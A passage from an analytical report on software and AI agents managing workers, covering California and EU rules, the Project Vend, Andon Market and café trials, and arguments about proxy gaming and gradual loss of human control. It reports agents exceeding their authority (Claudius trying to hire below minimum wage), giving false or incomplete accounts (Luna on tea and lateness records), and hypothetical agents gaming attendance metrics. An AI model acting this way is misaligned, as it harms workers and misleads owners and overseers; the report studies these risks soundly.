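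Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. He objected that it was too broad and would require notices about even the most harmless tools. He also wanted to see how well the state's new privacy regulations worked first. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced a successor, SB 947, in 2026.

From January 2027, the privacy regulations require larger businesses to give people notice and information if software replaces human judgement in decisions about pay, work allocation or dismissal. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the software's output, considers it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. The supervisor who signs thirty warnings at the start of a shift would fail that test. But a business whose reviewers pass it avoids these duties, and the regulations don't forbid automated dismissal as SB 7 would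 have done.

### The Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission wants to extend rules on algorithmic management from platforms to ordinary employers through a Quality Jobs Act. It opened a second round of consultation in July 2026. The plans also cover remote work and a right to disconnect, according to money.ro's *UE pregătește noi reguli pentru piața muncii* (2026). At the end of November the proposal was still awaiting adoption, and Commission vice-president Roxana Mînzatu hoped for a decision in early December. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text.

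Labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to assess a system's risks to health, equality and autonomy before introducing it and throughout its use. They also call for independent human review, a duty to suspend harmful systems and a ban on intrusive surveillance. Employers would remain responsible for software they buy. Unions broadly share these aims. Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026) reports that Susanna Salovaara, who heads the Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, fears the political climate will weaken the rules.

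BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, has opposed new legislation on algorithmic management. It argues that the GDPR, the AI Act and existing rules on safety and consultation already cover it, and that another law would add costs. The objection is strongest for duties to inform workers. From December 2027 an employer that uses AI to score calls will have to inform staff under both the GDPR and the AI Act, and a third notice might add little. A law limiting the targets themselves would overlap much less with existing rules because, as Aloisi and De Stefano point out, a system can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets.

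A duty to assess risks wouldn't necessarily change a target. Amazon's Elderwand team proposed a limit to protect pickers' backs, but the company didn't adopt it. A duty to suspend a harmful system would protect workers more, if someone other than the employer could decide when a system was harmful.

### A test of worker consultation

Aloisi and De Stefano also want unions to bargain over a system's design, because workers have little influence if they hear about it shortly before installation. They cite an OECD experiment as evidence that involving workers doesn't have to reduce productivity. In the experiment, described in *Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management*, researchers took a simulated management system to three German manufacturing firms. The system's design could be changed in ways that affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and members of the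 works council (the body employees elect to represent them) then discussed which design to adopt.

The groups agreed on a design that they believed would keep the productivity gains and improve jobs. This result rests on the participants' own judgement of a simulation, so it is weaker than Aloisi and De Stefano suggest when they write that consultation preserved the gains. Nobody measured a year's output or injuries under the chosen design. The OECD paper calls for tests with more participants, in other sectors and countries.

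German law may also have made agreement easier. An employer there needs the works council's consent, or a ruling from an arbitration board, before it introduces technology that can monitor workers' performance, so managers have a reason to compromise. At a warehouse where the employer only has to inform staff, managers could have the same discussion and still keep their original design.

### When a target is lawful but too high

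General safety law applies to targets in ordinary employment, but it doesn't define an unsafe pace. A 1989 EU directive requires employers to adapt work to the individual, partly to reduce the health effects of working at a "predetermined work-rate". It sets no maximum hourly rate and gives no method for calculating one. Washington State's safety regulator failed to convince a judge that Amazon's pace of work was hazardous, and an individual picker with back pain would find that even harder to prove.

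The law also does little to stop employers from raising a target just because workers have met it. AB 701 requires an employer to disclose a quota, but the employer can raise it after every good month as long as workers can still take their breaks and work safely. Under the GDPR, the new target is acceptable if the employer collected the data lawfully and didn't keep too much of it. Outside platform work, no EU rule on automated systems addresses whether people can keep up the pace for years.

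Suppose a warehouse stores only weekly rates, tells its pickers that the target is 99 items an hour and has a manager look carefully at every warning. One picker averages 94 because she checks each box for damage and asks for help with the heavy ones. She can demand a review, but the manager will find that the scanner worked, the conveyor never stopped and her rate was recorded correctly.

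## AI agents as managers of people

Here, an AI agent is a program built on a large language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as email, a web browser and a company card. A fixed scoring tool can show that a picker averages 94 items an hour, but somebody at the firm has to write any new rule. An agent that manages staff could also ask the picker about her rate, and it can choose what to measure, write the rules and hire people. It can change any of this without waiting for an engineer. An agent called Luna, for example, runs a shop in San Francisco and can watch its staff through security cameras. According to Moneywise, Luna updated the employee handbook after seeing an employee on a smartphone during a slow period.

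### An office shop with an AI chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that the AI company set up in its offices with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents. Claudius, a version of Anthropic's model Claude, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers. People approved its purchases, delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. Claudius lost money at first, so the companies gave it newer models and better tools, and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its boss. Seymour Cash set targets such as selling 100 items in a week.

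Under Cash, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the full price of an item. A refund on a $10 item costs as much as five 20% discounts. Cash also approved about eight of every nine requests to treat a customer leniently. The shop started to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of Cash, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. A checklist that required Claudius to research an item's cost and delivery time before quoting a price helped more.

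Anthropic's staff found Claudius easy to mislead. One of them convinced it, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius eventually announced that an employee called Mihir was the real chief executive, and people had to restore Cash to the post. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. Claudius also had no authority to employ anyone.

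### A shop and a café with human staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs began to let AI agents manage people. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the company leased a San Francisco shop, Andon Market, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. A second agent, Mona, which uses Google's Gemini model, runs a café in Stockholm. According to Fortune (2026), the café's lead agent advertised for a barista, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers.

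Both agents were extremely lenient. They approved all 26 requests for leave, according to 虎嗅网's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026), a Chinese account of the trials. One of Luna's employees wanted a day off for a friend's graduation but thought it better to work when nobody could cover the shift. Luna insisted that the employee go to the graduation, and the shop stayed closed that day. Mona offered one applicant more than they had asked for. Luna also agreed to let an employee work every day in May to save for a car, until people at Andon Labs intervened because working so many consecutive days would have broken local labour law.

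In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs believes this was the first time an AI boss had fired a person. Under Luna's own handbook, three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days required a written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. But the handbook was no longer in Luna's memory. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Andon Labs told Luna to search for the guidelines and consider whether the employee was "really the right fit".

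Even then, Luna first recommended a formal warning. It changed its recommendation to dismissal after someone at Andon Labs told it the employee had already received warnings, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. People then reviewed the decision and carried it out. It isn't clear what the earlier warnings were. Stan describes months of escalating warnings and extra training, while 虎嗅网 reports that Luna never formally warned anyone for any of the staff's 27 late arrivals.

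A spreadsheet could have enforced the rule sooner, because someone who is late for three-quarters of their shifts will have been late three times after about four shifts. Luna's discretion allowed it to excuse a late arrival when there was a good reason, but also to lose track of the rule.

| | Project Vend | Andon Market | Andon Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent controlled | Suppliers, prices, targets for another agent | Stock, prices, hours, hiring, shifts, leave, staff rules | Hiring, pay, leave, suppliers |
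| People kept | Approval of purchases, deliveries, shelving | Legal employment, physical work, review of the dismissal | Cooking and serving |
| Money | Few loss-making weeks by the end | About $60,000 of $100,000 left by September | Over $5,700 in early sales, under $5,000 of the budget left |

Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that Andon Labs' chief executive blames the shop's losses on Luna's lenient management and lack of business sense. Lateness can't be the whole explanation, since a reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon.

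### How the staff responded

One employee of the shop told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had, working under "a damn near non-entity". Felix Carson, a clerk who may be the same man, called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. But he said it was almost as if he ran the shop himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. Carson sometimes ignored instructions to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended.

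The employee who was later dismissed by Luna tested the AI's limits more openly. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes how Luna approved a trip to buy snacks with the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the employee went anyway. On another occasion, Luna told the employee to "STOP" because nobody else was watching the shop.

The baristas who worked for the AI agent Mona mostly had to deal with its strange purchases. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on the 120 eggs that Mona bought for a café with no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the baristas pointed out that they would probably explode. The baristas put Mona's odd purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them. Mona also often messaged the baristas outside working hours, according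 to PC Gamer.

Ynetnews reports that employees found working for an AI boss "nauseating" and "disgusting", but doesn't identify who said so. The shop workers interviewed elsewhere were much more relaxed. Their conditions were unusual, because Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. They might have responded differently to instructions from an agent that controlled their income.

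### Experiments and ordinary business

These trials, like the newer ones, are experiments by companies that build or test agents. In September 2026 Andon Labs opened its software, Pion, to other organisations, but only as a research preview with a waiting list. In November Skyfall AI introduced Steve-001, an agent that runs three businesses the company had bought. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that one business's monthly revenue had risen by 127.7%, while another's was still 3% below its level at purchase. The larger figure is hard to interpret without knowing the starting revenue, since a rise from $1,000 to $2,277 would also be 127.7%.

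Agents have had little success at starting businesses. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test in which AI models invent real businesses and compete for profit, eight of the businesses, including a translation service and a shop for funeral programmes, made 11 sales and lost $1,142 in total.

None of these results shows how well an agent manages people at an ordinary company. In most European firms, people still make the decisions about staff. Arguments about how agents would affect organisations therefore rest partly on theory and on evidence from simpler systems.

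### Managing from records that workers have shaped

One argument is that an agent at the top of a large organisation would have a distorted picture of it.

1. The agent knows the organisation mainly through records and messages.
2. People whose pay or jobs depend on those records have reason to shape them.
3. Errors that lean the same way add up when the agent combines many reports.
4. The agent can therefore be badly wrong about the whole even if every report looks plausible.

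Suppose 100 depots each handle about 1,000 parcels a day. Honest reports would be off by about 50 in either direction, and each depot adds 20 parcels to its count to look better. Nobody could spot the extra 20 at one depot. Across all 100, the random errors mostly cancel, leaving a total error of about 500 parcels, but the exaggerations add up to 2,000. Passing reports up through several levels can make this worse. If a depot, a region and a country each add 5%, the final figure is almost 16% too high.

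Amazon managers already hide hours to improve their team's figures, and couriers fake their locations. Project Vend adds some evidence that agents are easy to fool, since Claudius accepted a vote that nobody had shown it. An agent's own records can also be incomplete. According to TechFeed's summary of a report by The Decoder, Luna formally recorded six of the dismissed employee's 17 late arrivals.

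Owners may be misinformed because they depend on the agent's reports. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna claims that it approved orders and changes to employees' schedules without a person signing off. But Luna also told an NBC interviewer why it had chosen a particular brand of tea, then emailed within minutes to admit that the shop didn't sell tea.

Human bureaucracies also produce distorted records, as the planners who set factories' targets found. Anyone who calls this a new danger from AI needs to show that agents make the distortion worse, perhaps because they can't visit a depot and look around. Even with cameras, the agent Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover for a coaster.

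AI agents might also need crude measures, such as items picked per hour, less than other software does. An agent that reads every message could notice that a warehouse picker who averages 94 items an hour also reports more damaged boxes than anyone else, and check those reports against customers' returns. The argument for using agents this way is strongest where they can check what workers tell them against something the workers don't control. It is weaker where agents rely on conversations alone, because workers can learn what to say, as call-centre workers do with sympathetic phrases. Language models that score calls can also change their scores because of irrelevant details.

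Step four is sound for any large organisation, but nobody has shown that agents would do worse than human managers. A chain of shops could test this by putting agents in charge of half its shops, having outsiders count the stock in all of them, and then tying bonuses to the reported figures. If the gap between reported and counted stock grew more under the agents, the problem described in the argument would be a real drawback of using them.

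### Gaining by changing people

Another argument is that training can favour harmful management decisions even if nobody intended them. A developer trains or selects a system for a measured result, such as accurate forecasts or high output. Because the system controls hiring, shifts or instructions, it can change how people behave and who stays. Some of those changes raise the measured result without helping the workers or the owner, and training will favour them because the measure doesn't count the harm. A firm's performative power, its ability to change people's behaviour through its algorithm, limits how much the firm can gain this way.

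An AI agent that schedules workers might be scored on the share of shifts that go as planned. In a shop with ten workers who are scheduled equally often, eight might turn up for 98% of their shifts, and the other two, who care for sick relatives, for 80%. Overall, 94.4% of shifts would go as planned. The agent could raise this to 98% by giving those two no more shifts, but no worker would have become more reliable, and the shop may lose its two best salespeople.

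The trials with Claude and Gemini don't test this argument well. Anthropic did not train a special model to run its shop, and the reports on Luna and Mona don't describe any training on the shop's or café's results. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from training models to be helpful, which led them to make decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". This would explain why Luna closed the shop for a graduation. It also suggests that training can strongly affect how an agent treats staff. A developer who rewarded profit instead might get a much harsher manager.

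Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, shares this concern. He told Inc. that developers increasingly train models "to be more ruthless and follow goals". When his company replayed Luna's case with other models, the most advanced ones also chose dismissal, while weaker ones hesitated more. Luna's handbook allowed dismissal, and Petersson thinks a human manager would have acted much earlier, so this result isn't evidence of ruthlessness. The stronger models may have applied the rule better.

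A more useful test would include employees whose records look bad but who did nothing wrong, such as someone recorded as late because of a faulty clock. Developers could train one version of a model to increase a shop's profit, leave another unchanged, and give both the same cases. If the first version fired more of these employees, that would support the argument.

Workers can leave a harsh manager, which limits what an agent can demand. But when people leave because a schedule doesn't suit them, the agent's figures may improve. For example, if two carers resigned after a month of early shifts, attendance would rise just as if the agent had stopped scheduling them. Leaving also helps less if the next employer uses an agent built on the same model. Resignations protect workers best when they reduce something the agent measures, such as sales when the shop has to close for lack of staff.

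### A firm without supervisors

Some mistakes in a work log can't be found from the log alone, and supervisors correct some of these because they see the work or know the worker. A firm that replaces these middle managers with an AI agent to save on salaries loses those corrections. Unless someone else makes them, more mistakes will affect pay and dismissals.

At Andon Market, the researchers took over much of this work. Without them, Luna might have overlooked the lateness for longer or exhausted a willing employee. A research company can supervise one small shop this closely, but doing the same across a chain would be expensive. If agents in 500 shops each made 40 decisions about staff a week, and checking each decision took five minutes, the chain would need about 42 full-time reviewers. These reviewers would in effect be middle managers, but they would know less about each shop than a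 manager who worked there.

Employees also corrected the agents. The baristas explained about the eggs, and Carson stayed on the sales floor when Luna told him to work in the back. He could do this because Luna didn't penalize him for it. If the system had logged every ignored instruction and cut his pay, he would have had to choose between keeping his full pay and doing what he thought was best for the shop.

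Removing supervisors also has benefits, because some misuse the records. An agent has time to hear every explanation, at any hour, and doesn't need to favour a friend. But to correct a record, it has to tell true explanations from false ones. Luna was sympathetic to nearly everyone, which spared people undeserved warnings but didn't make its information more accurate.

The trials support this argument more than the other two, because people had to step in where the agent failed. That support could weaken as agents get better at remembering and checking facts. To test this, an employer could plant the same false entries in the records of sites with and without supervisors, and cancel any resulting penalties afterwards. If agents working alone caught as many false entries as supervisors did, the argument would be much weaker.

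### Getting what can be measured

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) argues more broadly that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading someone to vote for a candidate, but much less well for goals that are harder to measure, such as helping that person decide whether they should. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it can search through far more strategies for reaching a measurable goal.

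He accepts that proxies will work for a while. A police force that tries to reduce complaints may first do so by treating people better. Later, it may find it easier to suppress complaints or hide its failures. People will notice such problems at first and improve the measures. But as the systems grow more complex, people will need AI to find and fix the faults, and will have to judge its work by what they can measure. In the end, human reasoning can no longer keep up with the manipulation, and people gradually lose control of where society is going. (The essay also describes a separate danger, from AI systems that seek influence for themselves.)

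Project Vend is a small example of the early stage. Discounts fell under Seymour Cash while refunds rose, but Anthropic counted both and could see what had happened. The later stage, in which people can no longer correct the measures, is a prediction. Human bureaucracies also pursue numerical targets, but this is consistent with Christiano's claim that AI will widen an existing gap. A stronger objection is that AI can also help auditors. A model that reads every transaction might have flagged the refunds on the first day.

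Researchers could measure which side is winning by how long a faulty metric stays in use. Managers of delivery platforms sometimes noticed a new trick within a week or two. Using audits that neither people nor agents control, researchers could compare how long tricks go undiscovered at firms run by each. If the delay kept growing under agents even as firms spent more on auditing, Christiano would have a strong case. If it shrank, the reply about better auditors would look right.

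### Institutions that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence even if no AI ever tried to seize power. Economies and governments serve people partly because people can vote, shop elsewhere and protest, and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and staff offices. As AI takes over more of this work, institutions have less reason to respond to human needs. Competition pushes each of them to adopt AI, and changes in one affect the others. For example, a company with few employees might use its profits to lobby for laws that suit it. People could eventually be unable to reverse the process.

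The couriers in Delhi illustrate the first part of this argument, because the platform raised their pay when they stopped taking orders. A platform with delivery robots could have ignored them, but an agent that manages people still depends on their work. Andon Market had to close when one employee went to a graduation, so its staff would have considerable power in a dispute. The agent mainly replaces managers, who can themselves refuse to enforce a target they consider unfair.

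Owners can also change a system that treats people badly. University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes ClueBot, a Wikipedia program that caught about 70% of the edits identified as vandalism but sometimes overruled contributors' edits. After contributors objected to some of its decisions, its developers refined the rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge it.

ClueBot is an encouraging example, but its developers had to win approval in a public debate that lasted weeks. Employees usually have no such say in the software that manages them. Owners may also reject a change meant to protect workers, as Amazon did with Project Elderwand's limit on picking. Kulveit and colleagues would add that an owner who pays for more human oversight than rivals do can end up at a competitive disadvantage.

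The disagreement is therefore about whether owners who need fewer workers will still make concessions to them. Researchers could test this by following similar firms as some hand more work to AI, and recording what each does when a tenth of its staff resign or strike. If the firms that rely more on AI are less likely to raise pay or relax their rules, that would support Kulveit and colleagues. Andon Market isn't suitable for this test, because its staff have guaranteed pay and three people can barely keep it open.
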